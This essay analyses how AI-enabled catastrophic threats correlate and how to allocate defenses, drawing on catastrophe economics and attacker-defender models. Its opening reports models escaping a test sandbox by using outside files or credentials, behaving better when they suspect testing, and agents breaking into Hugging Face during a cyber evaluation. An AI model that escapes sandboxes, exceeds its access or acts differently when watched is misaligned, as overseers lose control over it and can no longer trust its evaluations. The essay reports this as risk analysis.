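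The risk of losing control of a model depends on its behavior as well as its ability, and a more capable model can behave better. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is not supposed to leave. In most scenarios, a model could succeed only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Yet an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled vulnerability discovery compared with Mythos 5.1. The drop in escapes may overstate the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude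 models did, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than in ordinary use.

Events in the summer of 2026 linked cyber ability and loss of control more closely. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. CSIS describes this as an early case of dangerous capabilities and loss of control multiplying each other's risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and, separately, Astra's possible Critical rating as signs of growing risk. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain how its models behave. A system that can break into other computers has more ways to escape control, so these two threats will probably be somewhat correlated even if developers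 make their models better behaved.

### From capability to harm

Even if AI abilities were perfectly correlated, catastrophes might not be. An attack also takes a person who wants to carry it out, access to a suitable model, and often materials and practical skill. How correlated the catastrophes are depends on which of these requirements is hardest to meet.

Suppose two attacks need the same breakthrough in AI capability, and each also needs its own independent attacker with the means and the motive. If the breakthrough has a 20% chance and each attacker has a 50% chance of being ready, each attack has a 10% chance, and both happen with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. If the breakthrough instead has a 50% chance and each attacker has a 20% chance of being ready, each attack still has a 10% chance, but both happen with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%. The attacks depend on the same breakthrough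 in both cases, but the correlation between them is 0.44 in the first and 0.11 in the second.

If two threats need the same breakthrough, which has probability a, and their other requirements are independent, the chance that both occur is 1/a times what it would be if the threats were independent. As the breakthrough becomes certain, 1/a falls to 1 and the correlation disappears. So once dangerous abilities are common, the threats may be larger but less correlated, unless their remaining requirements are linked.

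Those requirements differ by threat. A cyberattacker can do nearly everything from a computer, while a biological attacker needs materials and has to grow living organisms. Someone running a manipulation campaign needs an audience. Loss of control doesn't require a malicious person, only a system with enough ability and access and a tendency to act outside its instructions.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with the laboratory part by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with the help of mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) of the others. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Still, the result shows why a high score on a biology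 benchmark is poor evidence that a novice can now do the work.

Newer models may help more. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished a biological design task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But this was their own estimate, and their output was written reports, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Attackers may also have little reason to use a new ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of about fifty specialists, who broadly agreed that cyberattackers had adopted AI only gradually. Phishing and stolen passwords still worked and still made money. The meeting preceded the 2026 jump in AI's cyber ability, but the argument about incentives holds as long as the old methods keep working, however good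 AI becomes. In biology, the people to watch may already have laboratory skills. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development," though such use does not prove that they intended to build a weapon.

Access can differ even between two products built on the same weights. Infobae reports that on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. OpenAI did no further training for GPT-Rosalind-6, but changed what it will answer and restricted it to approved organizations. An outsider using Astra therefore gets less biological help than the weights could provide, while approved users may get a great deal.

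### Other shared drivers

Several threats can also rise together if a developer releases a model's weights or someone steals them, because many people may then gain several dangerous abilities on the same day. Safeguards that run outside the model, such as filters on its answers, do not come with the copy, and a thief can train the copy further to remove refusals. Participants at the 2025 meeting told the Federation of American Scientists that many leading AI companies had security closer to that of a university or start-up than an organization guarding sensitive national technology. They were particularly worried about groups that could not train such a model themselves but could turn a stolen one into a weapon.

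In the one-factor model, a theft of model weights immediately raises the common driver, even if no AI system has become more capable. Protecting the weights would lower several threats together, and so would limiting distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. CNA reports that OpenAI is seeing more distillation attempts. A distilled copy may be less capable than the original, but its owner can run it without the original developer's supervision.

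A shared driver can also raise several risks by making society more vulnerable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three at once, as attackers become more capable, institutions come to rely on systems they do not fully understand, and there is less time to respond when something fails. The three terms would then not be independent, which makes the formula unreliable. An attack can also raise other risks directly, as when a cyberattack on hospitals weakens the response to an outbreak.

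Some links between threats make one rarer as another becomes more common, which would partly offset the effect of a shared driver. Attackers who concentrate on one target have less time for another, and they may switch when the first becomes harder to hit.

Nobody can settle the balance by counting past catastrophes, because too few have happened. Even a thousand-year record would not be enough. If two threats each had a 10% chance per decade of causing a catastrophe, the record would contain on average one decade with both catastrophes if the threats were independent, and about three under the one-factor model with r = 0.5. But independent threats would produce three or more such decades by chance in about 8% of thousand-year records. The count would also be informative only if AI stayed the same for the whole thousand years.

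## Does averting one catastrophe make averting the others worth more or less?

Two protections are substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other, and complements if having one raises it. Economists who study catastrophes that leave people poorer have found that protections against them are substitutes, while philosophers who study human extinction treat protections as complements. Their answers differ because they make different assumptions about what remains after the first catastrophe.

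### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine a society that consumes 1 unit of goods and services today and expects to consume the same amount at some future date. Two catastrophes will certainly strike before that date unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, so one would leave 0.5 units and both would leave 0.25. To avert either, society must give up a share of its consumption at both dates.

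How much it would give up depends on its risk aversion, written η, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η = 2, the well-being from consuming C units is −1/C. A fall from 1 unit to 0.5 lowers well-being by 1 (from −1 to −2), while a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by 2 (from −2 to −4). The second halving does more harm, even though it removes less consumption, because people are already poorer when it happens.

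If society does nothing, its well-being over the two dates is −1 − 4 = −5. If it gives up a share w of its consumption to avert one catastrophe, its well-being is −(1 + 2)/(1 − w). The most it would give up is the share that makes this equal −5, which is 40%. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| What society buys | Well-being without it | Well-being with it | Most society would pay |
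|---|---|---|---|
| Averting one catastrophe while the other still looms | −5 | −3/(1 − w) | 40% |
| Averting one catastrophe when it is the only one | −3 | −2/(1 − w) | 33% |
| Averting both | −5 | −2/(1 − w) | 60% |

The protections are substitutes, since averting one catastrophe lowers the value of averting the other from 40% of consumption to 33%. Suppose each costs 35% to avert. An official who assessed either catastrophe separately, with the other still unaverted, would recommend averting it, because 40% is more than 35%. But society should avert exactly one, because its well-being is −5 if it averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. After averting one, it would pay only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% cost.

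In this calculation, the second protection takes 35% of the consumption left after the first. If each protection instead took 35% of the original consumption, buying both would leave society with 30% of that consumption and a well-being of −6.67, which is worse than doing nothing.

The result depends on η being greater than 1. When η = 1, well-being is the logarithm of consumption, so each halving of consumption lowers well-being by the same amount. Society would then pay about 29% to avert either catastrophe, whether or not it also faced the other. Martin and Pindyck prove that the simple rule of averting every catastrophe for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost is correct when well-being is logarithmic. They report that researchers in finance and macroeconomics usually put η between 2 and 5, or even higher.

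### The hurdle for a second protection

Martin and Pindyck's full model has no end date. Consumption grows steadily, but catastrophes of several types arrive at random, each independently of the others, and every arrival permanently lowers consumption. Society can eliminate a type by paying a permanent tax. Let wᵢ be the largest share of consumption society would give up to eliminate type i while the others remain, and τᵢ the tax it would actually have to pay. The benefit Bᵢ and cost Kᵢ, measured in well-being, are

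Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

Benefits in this form add up, while costs multiply. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score, where

score = (1 + the sum of the Bᵢ in the set) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ) in the set)

and doing nothing scores 1. If society averts catastrophe 1 alone, the score is (1 + B₁)/(1 + K₁). Adding catastrophe 2 changes it to (1 + B₁ + B₂)/((1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)), which is higher only if

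B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

If catastrophe 2 were the only candidate, its ratio of benefit to cost would only have to exceed 1. The more society gains from averting catastrophe 1, the higher that ratio must be to justify averting catastrophe 2.

In one of their examples, η is 3, and society would pay 60% of consumption to avert catastrophe 1 and 20% to avert catastrophe 2. Averting catastrophe 2 costs 10%. B₁ is then 5.25, so the hurdle is 6.25, and B₂/K₂ is about 2.4, which is below the hurdle. Society should not avert catastrophe 2, although doing so is worth twice its cost when considered on its own. Once catastrophe 1 has been averted, society would pay only 4.3% of its remaining consumption to avert catastrophe 2.

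Choosing protections in order of merit can also fail. In another example with η = 2, averting catastrophe X has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while averting Y and averting Z each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| X | 1.33 |
| Y | 1.28 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |

A planner who starts with the best single choice picks X, adds Y and then stops, because adding Z would lower the score. This misses the best combination, Y and Z. When η = 2, a score of 1.41 means that society is as well off as it would be with no protections and 41% more consumption forever, so even the small difference between 1.39 and 1.41 matters.

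Ranking catastrophes by the ratio of benefit to cost does not always work either. Martin and Pindyck give a case in which averting one catastrophe has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4, and averting a second has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4. The first has the higher ratio, 20 compared with 9, but averting only the second scores 7.4, while averting only the first or averting both scores about 6.4. In general the planner has to compare every combination. Four threats have only 16 combinations, so the hard part for AI threats would be estimating the benefits and costs.

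The best choice can also change abruptly with risk aversion (η). When Martin and Pindyck randomly drew the benefits and costs of averting eight catastrophes, the best policy at η = 5 was to avert only the largest, the "doomsday" catastrophe. At η = 4, it was better to avert two others instead.

Much of this matters less to a planner who has a fixed budget to divide. The total tax is then the same whatever the money buys, so the best division is the one with the largest sum of benefits. Martin and Pindyck also show that reducing the frequency of a catastrophe by a share p has a benefit of pBᵢ. The planner can therefore equate marginal returns, as when losses are additive, using Bᵢ in place of expected harm. Other threats don't disturb the comparison, because in this model of independent catastrophes they multiply every Bᵢ by the same factor. The fact that protections are substitutes then affects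 how large the budget should be more than how to divide it. (Projects that cannot be scaled down still need to be compared in combination, since they may not fit the budget exactly.)

Some policies reduce two catastrophes at once. To include one in the model, Martin and Pindyck split each catastrophe into the part that the policy removes and the part that it leaves, and then treat the two removed parts as a single catastrophe with a single cost. Suppose better security for AI models would halve two threats with benefits of 0.4 and 0.2, at a cost of 0.25. An agency responsible for only one threat would count a benefit of 0.2 or 0.1 and refuse to pay. The combined benefit is 0.3, which is more than the cost, so a planner responsible for both should buy it. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below unless a source is named.)

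### Seven real catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven catastrophes, using what they call rough numbers. One of the seven is a "mega-virus", a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza.

| Catastrophe | Expected number per year | Average fall in consumption | Cost of averting | Most society would pay, η = 2 | Most society would pay, η = 4 | Avert at η = 2? | Avert at η = 4? |
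|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No | No |

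Each catastrophe in the table is worth averting on its own, because society would pay more than the cost of averting it. Yet society should avert only five of the seven at η = 2 and four at η = 4. At η = 4, the amounts society would pay to avert each catastrophe alone add up to 91% of consumption, but it would pay only 44% to avert all seven together.

When risk aversion (η) is 2, society would pay slightly more to avert bioterrorism than to avert a climate catastrophe. At η = 4 it would pay more than twice as much to avert the climate catastrophe, which is a tenth as frequent but much more severe. Martin and Pindyck also assumed that a bioterrorist attack would kill few people and do most of its harm through panic and lost trade, which fits AI-enabled attacks poorly. If AI helped someone release a pathogen that spread like the 1918 virus, the figures for a mega-virus would be a better guide.

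Those figures already include deaths. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that people would pay far more to avoid a pandemic that kills 5% of them than to avoid a 5% fall in consumption, because those who die lose everything, whereas the fall takes a little from everyone. To compare the two, Martin and Pindyck draw on studies of how much people pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and value a life at six times lifetime consumption. They calculate that, at that value, a given chance of death is at least as bad as a fall in consumption five times as large, so a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people counts as a 17.5% fall.

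Martin and Pindyck's later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), estimated that society would give up 10% or more of its annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because it also faces the risk of severe economic contractions. The risk of pandemics also makes people willing to pay more to avoid such contractions. So the value of preventing a cyberattack that does only economic damage could depend on how well a country has protected itself against biological attack.

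### Catastrophes that end everything

A terminal catastrophe leaves nothing for a later one to destroy. To survive, a society must escape every terminal threat it faces, so what matters is the chance that at least one of them happens. For two threats, this is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Removing A lowers P(A or B) to P(B), a reduction of P(A) − P(A and B). Removing B lowers it by P(B) − P(A and B), and removing both lowers it to zero, a reduction of P(A or B). Removing both is therefore worth more than the sum of removing each alone, by exactly the joint probability, P(A and B). The table shows this for two threats with a 10% chance each.

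| | Independent (joint probability 1%) | Joint probability 5% | Always together (joint probability 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any catastrophe without defenses | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Reduction from removing one threat | 9 points | 5 points | 0 points |
| Reduction from removing both | 19 points | 15 points | 10 points |
| Excess over the sum of the separate reductions | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points |

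Removing A does no good in a world where B would have happened anyway, and the higher the joint probability, the more of A's 10% falls in such worlds. But once A is gone, removing B is worth 10 points in every column. Defending against only one of two strongly correlated terminal threats is therefore a poor use of money.

The ranking that holds when catastrophes make each other worse can reverse when they are terminal. In the earlier example of three 10% threats, where A and B had a joint probability of 5% and C was independent, eliminating A saved more than eliminating C. If all three are terminal, the chance of survival without defenses is 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%. Eliminating A raises it to 81%, and eliminating C raises it to 85%, so a planner who can eliminate only one should choose C.

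When two threats are independent, an extra percentage point of survival chance is worth more against the threat that humanity is less likely to survive. If s₁ and s₂ are the chances of surviving each threat, raising s₁ by a small amount x raises overall survival by x·s₂, while raising s₂ by x raises it by x·s₁. Elga, a philosopher who has studied how people divide money among threats to human existence, describes two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the overall chance of survival 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. He credits the point to Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord.

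A reader of Elga's summary objected that this hardly matters when each threat is unlikely. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when each survival chance is above 90%, and said that Ord makes the same point about very small risks. With survival chances of 90% and 99%, a small improvement against the more dangerous threat is worth only 10% more than the same improvement against the other.

The objection is sound for independent threats but weaker for correlated ones. Two independent 1% threats have only a 0.01% chance of both occurring, so removing one reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.99 points, almost the full 1%. If a common driver raised that joint chance to 0.5%, removing one threat would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 0.5 points. Small risks therefore don't justify ignoring dependence among terminal threats.

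Most real defenses stop only part of a threat, which makes them much weaker complements. If one defense stops a share a of threat A and another independently stops a share b of threat B, the excess is a × b × P(A and B). When each threat has a 10% probability and their joint probability is 5%, two defenses that each stop half of their threat have an excess of 1.25 percentage points. If each stops a tenth, the excess is only 0.05 points. Dependence still lowers what each defense achieves on its own. Stopping a tenth of A reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 points, compared with a full point if A were the only threat.

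### Why background risk hardly changes the division

Other threats can also reduce the value of averting a terminal catastrophe by shortening the future that averting it would protect. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of the value of biosecurity often ignore this. If people are saved from an extinction-level pandemic this century, something else might wipe them out in the next. If the total risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is only four when r is 20%.

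Let b be the part of r that comes from biological threats. In Thorstad's model, a measure that reduces b by 1% for one century is worth 0.01b/r centuries. If r is 20% instead of 2%, the same measure is worth a tenth as much. This could be a good reason to spend money on global health instead of preventing extinction, but it isn't a reason to prioritize one extinction threat over another, because the value of reducing the risk of extinction from loss of control is divided by the same r.

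Protections that last for many centuries are strong complements. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates that lowering r from 20% to 18% in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century, while lowering it from 20% to 2% is worth 45 centuries. The second reduction is nine times as large but worth 81 times as much. The value still depends only on the total reduction in r, so money should still go wherever it lowers r most. Thorstad doubts that anyone today can lower risks in the distant future by much.

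His biosecurity model assumes that biological and non-biological extinction never happen in the same century. This sets their joint probability to zero, so the model cannot show how correlation among extinction threats should affect the division of the budget.

### Which model fits which AI threat

A single formula covers both answers. Let L_A and L_B be the harm that each catastrophe does alone and L_AB the harm they do together. If removing one threat leaves the probability of the other unchanged, then

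value of removing both − sum of the values of removing each = P(A and B) × (L_A + L_B − L_AB)

If the catastrophes make each other worse, L_AB is larger than L_A + L_B, so the right-hand side is negative and the protections are substitutes. If both are terminal, they do no more harm together than either would alone, so the right-hand side is positive and the protections are complements. If the losses add up, the right-hand side is zero. Correlation can change the size of the effect through the joint probability, but the harms determine its sign.

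Martin and Pindyck's model suits most AI-enabled cyberattacks reasonably well, because they would leave a society poorer but still functioning, and it could be attacked again. The model suits manipulation less well because distrust of elections is hard to express as lost consumption, though a manipulation campaign is unlikely to be terminal by itself. Biological attacks mostly fit the model once it includes deaths, but a pathogen that killed nearly everyone would be terminal. Whether the model suits loss of control depends on severity. What Stix and colleagues call "strict" loss of control is terminal by definition, while people could survive the "bounded" kind and still face other threats.

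A portfolio that covers all four threats therefore mixes survivable and terminal catastrophes. Suppose a cyberattack has a 10% chance and would do 100 units of harm, while strict loss of control has a 1% chance and would destroy everything, a loss of 10,000 units. The chance of both is 0.5%. Preventing the cyberattack saves an expected 9.5 units, preventing loss of control saves 99.5, and preventing both saves 109.5. The two protections are complements, but together they save only half a unit more than the sum of their separate savings, so the planner loses little by treating the threats separately.

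That calculation assumes that both threats share a cause, such as a jump in AI capability. In the 0.5% of cases where both happen, the cyberattack might instead be what lets the AI system escape control. Preventing the attack would then also prevent the escape, saving 59.5 units, more than six times as much. The protections would also become substitutes, since either one could stop the loss of control in those cases. The correlation is the same under either assumption, so a planner who measured only correlation could badly undervalue the cyber defense.

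## Does safety depend on the weakest defense, the strongest or the total?

Many protections depend on the efforts of several people or organizations. Economists traditionally assumed that these efforts simply add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If contributor i makes an effort xᵢ, the protection that society gets may be

- summation: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
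- weakest-link: the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ
- best-shot: the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

His example of a weakest link was a system of dikes around an island. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are.

### How each structure divides the money

Screening of DNA orders is close to a weakest-link case. A buyer turned away by one supplier can try another, so the public is only about as safe as the laxest supplier makes it. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes screening as voluntary and inconsistent across the industry. It also predicts that screening will become a larger part of suppliers' costs as DNA gets cheaper to make, which gives them a reason to do less of it. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 failed a test by researchers at MIT.

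Vaccine development is a best-shot case. If five laboratories each develop a vaccine during an outbreak and one vaccine works well, factories can make that one for everybody, and the other four add little.

With software patching, safety depends mostly on the total. When criminals use AI to search the internet for computers with a known flaw, each organization that has fixed the flaw leaves them fewer computers to break into. Within a single organization, though, patching is closer to a weakest-link case, because an intruder may need only one unpatched server to get in.

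The table shows what 12 units of money buy when three contributors share them in different ways and each unit buys one unit of effort. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.)

| Division of the money | Weakest-link | Best-shot | Summation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

In a weakest-link case, money should go to the weakest contributor until all provide equal protection. This may require unequal spending, since a small DNA supplier without software staff may need more help than a large one to reach the same standard. In a best-shot case, the planner should concentrate on the most promising contributor. But if nobody knows which vaccine will work, funding several can be better because only one has to succeed. Under summation, the division makes no difference here because every unit of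 money buys the same effort. If returns diminish, the planner should equalize marginal returns, as when losses are additive.

The structure also affects how much people will do without public money. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found in experiments that people left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. A player who does too little under the weakest-link rule loses protection along with everyone else, while under the best-shot rule he can wait for someone else to succeed. That incentive to wait strengthens the case for public funding of vaccines.

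DNA suppliers do not fit the weakest-link experiment well, because a lax supplier saves money while other people bear most of the harm. Better screening at the strictest suppliers would not fix this. A government would do more good by paying for screening at the laxest ones, or by requiring every supplier to screen.

### Correlation can help or hurt

Suppose two defenses each fail 10% of the time. If society needs both to hold, the system fails whenever at least one defense fails. If either is enough, the system fails only when both defenses fail.

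| | Failures are independent | Both fail together 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Society needs both defenses to hold | System fails 19% of the time | System fails 15% of the time |
| Either defense is enough | System fails 1% of the time | System fails 5% of the time |

Each percentage point that correlation adds to the probability of joint failure lowers the system's risk by one point in the top row, as it did with two terminal threats, and raises it by one point in the bottom row.

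To get through a decade without a catastrophe, society needs its defenses against all four threats to hold. But the layers of defense against each threat back each other up. For example, if a supplier fills a dangerous DNA order, quarantine may still contain the outbreak.

It therefore matters which defenses share a weakness. Suppose each of two threats is certain to test its own two layers of defense. Every layer fails 10% of the time, and a threat gets through only if both of its layers fail. Two layers that share a weakness fail together 5% of the time.

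| | At least one threat gets through | Both get through |
|---|---|---|
| All four layers fail independently | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| The two layers against each threat share a weakness | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Each layer shares a weakness with a layer against the other threat | 1.75% | 0.25% |

The chance that both threats get through is the same in the last two rows, but the chance that at least one does is more than five times as high when the layers against the same threat share a weakness. A ministry that can buy software from only two companies should therefore use a different company for each layer against a given threat, even if that means both companies work on both threats.

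At least one threat gets through slightly less often in the bottom row than under complete independence, but which is safer depends on how the harms combine. If losses add up, the two are equally good, because on average 0.02 threats get through in each case. If the catastrophes make each other worse, independence is better, because both threats get through 25 times as often with the shared weakness. The shared weakness is an advantage whenever two catastrophes together do less than twice the harm of one, as when either alone would be terminal.

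### Attackers who choose their target

Safety often depends on the weakest defense because the attacker can choose which defense to face. Suppose nine of ten DNA suppliers stop 95% of dangerous orders and the tenth stops none. If buyers pick a supplier at random, 14.5% of dangerous orders get through. If they know which supplier doesn't screen, they can all order from it, and every dangerous order gets through. Raising the nine good suppliers to 99% would lower the share that gets through with random buying from 14.5% to 10.9%, but it wouldn't stop buyers who know about the tenth supplier.

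The best-known evidence that attackers switch methods comes from airports. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical method that tracks how different types of attack affect one another over time. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings. In the long run, fortifying embassies reduced attacks in which people were held inside seized buildings, but it also increased assassinations.

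According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders estimated that attackers replaced hijackings one for one with other complex operations. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime policies, reports a similar pattern in Lum, Kennedy and Sherley's review of five studies. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The effect on total attacks was not statistically significant.

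Despite these figures, airport security may still have had some overall benefit, because a real reduction can fail to reach statistical significance. The five studies are also weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, since four of them used data from the same two decades. Public Safety Canada notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

Counting attacks can also mislead, because a defense may make attackers switch to an attack that does more or less harm than the one they had planned. Suppose a new defense makes a group give up an attack that would have done 100 units of harm and choose another. The defense prevents 40 units of harm if the replacement does 60, but adds 20 if the replacement does 120. The group might not have planned the more harmful attack first because attackers also care about cost and publicity. According to the US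 National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but more human suffering.

### Defending several targets

*Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), a working paper by the political scientist Robert Powell, argues that the US Department of Homeland Security did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and could misallocate a lot of money as a result. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) and *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) model a defender who divides a budget among sites before an attacker decides where to strike.

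Let aᵢ be what a successful attack on target i is worth to the attacker, and sᵢ(xᵢ) the chance that the attack succeeds when the defender has spent xᵢ on that target. The attacker attacks the target with the highest aᵢ·sᵢ(xᵢ). In the 2009 model, the defender's best plan is to make that highest value as low as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently.

For example, an attacker might value three targets at 80, 40 and 10. An attack on an undefended target is certain to succeed, and each unit of money spent defending a target halves the chance that an attack on it succeeds.

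| Budget | Best division | Attacker's expected gain at each target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 20, 20, 10 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 0 | 10, 10, 10 |
| 8 | 4, 3, 1 | 5, 5, 5 |

With three units, the defender should leave the least valuable target undefended, because the attacker can expect to gain more elsewhere. That target is worth defending only once the others are so well defended that the attacker would expect to gain just as much from striking it. An equal split of three units would leave expected gains of 40, 20 and 5, so the attacker would strike the first target and expect to gain twice as much as under the best division.

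Equalizing the attacker's gains and equalizing marginal returns can lead to opposite allocations. Suppose a successful attack would cause 80 units of harm at either a power plant or a port. Halving the risk takes one unit of money at the plant and two at the port, and the budget is three units.

| Units spent on plant and port | Expected harm if an attacker strikes the plant | Expected harm if an attacker strikes the port | Average if an accident is equally likely at either |
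|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 and 1 | 20 | 57 | 38 |

The extra unit should go to the plant if the threat is accidents, because it adds more safety there. If the threat is an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, the unit should go to the port, because otherwise the attacker will strike there.

In practice, the defender rarely knows what attackers want. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, adds this uncertainty and applies the same model to different types of attack as well as different places. Uncertainty gives the defender a reason to spread the budget. She points out that no one would spend an entire security budget on smallpox, because potential attackers may not have the virus or may fear infecting their own communities. But she finds that leaving low-value targets undefended is still often best, especially when the budget is small.

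In Bier's model, a target can be too secure. Once attackers have almost no chance of success there, more protection mainly pushes them toward other targets, which may matter more. For the same reason, one central planner does better than separate owners who each protect only themselves. AI developers are like the separate owners, because a developer that tightens its safeguards may send some of its worst users to a competitor. The defender in the model also does better by making its defenses public, since a defense can't divert attackers who don't know about it.

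Attackers can't easily avoid some defenses by switching targets. Powell's 2007 paper includes border security, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. Preventing the theft of an AI model's weights works similarly, because it denies thieves the model whatever they planned to do with it.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a harsher problem, in which the attacker needs to win at only one target and the defender has to hold them all. They find that the defender sometimes gives up altogether. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the full solution. If the two sides spend x_D and x_A on a target, the defender holds it with probability x_D/(x_D + x_A). Let v_D be what holding all n targets is worth to the defender, and v_A what taking at least one is worth to the attacker.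 The defender always protects every target if

v_D ≥ (n − 1)·v_A

and otherwise protects nothing with probability 1 − v_D/((n − 1)·v_A).

Kovenock and colleagues give an example with four targets and v_D = 200. If v_A = 40, the defender spends 16.1 units on each target, five times the attacker's 3.2. It holds any given target 83% of the time, but all four only 48% of the time. If v_A = 80, the defender gives up 17% of the time, and when it fights, it holds all four only 32% of the time. Adding targets makes defense harder because the threshold rises with n.

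In Powell's model, the defender abandons the least attractive targets and protects the rest. In Clark and Konrad's, losing one target is as bad as losing them all, so the defender protects either every target or none.

Kovenock and colleagues tested the model on 96 students. In theory, the attacker should attack all four targets, but more than half the time the students attacked at most one, and they attacked all four less than 25% of the time. Both sides also spent more than the theory predicts. The model did correctly predict that when v_A rose, attackers would spend more and win more often, while defenders would spend less. It is therefore better at predicting who will gain from a change than where an attacker will strike.

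### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

A planner should reduce a defense's estimated value only to the extent that attackers are likely to switch to something else. Enders found that terrorists moved to attacks similar to the ones they gave up. A ransomware gang that can no longer get into hospitals will probably try schools. It is unlikely to start growing pathogens, which requires different skills and would not earn it a ransom. Attackers are therefore more likely to switch within each of the four threats than between them.

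Accidents and natural disasters, unlike attackers, do not adapt to defenses. A higher flood wall does not make an earthquake more likely, and better ventilation in one laboratory does not cause a leak in another. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model this difference and find that extra protection can make an attacker give up, because an attack is no longer worthwhile, or try harder to offset the lower chance of success. Money spent against deliberate attacks can therefore achieve more or less than it appears to, which changes how worthwhile it is to spend on natural disasters instead.

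Measures that work against both deliberate and accidental harm keep part of their value even if attackers adapt. Powell's 2007 paper considers public health, which deals with both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. A new hospital ward might prevent 30 units of harm from natural outbreaks and 20 from attacks. If every attacker switched to a target the ward cannot protect, it would still prevent the 30 units from natural outbreaks.

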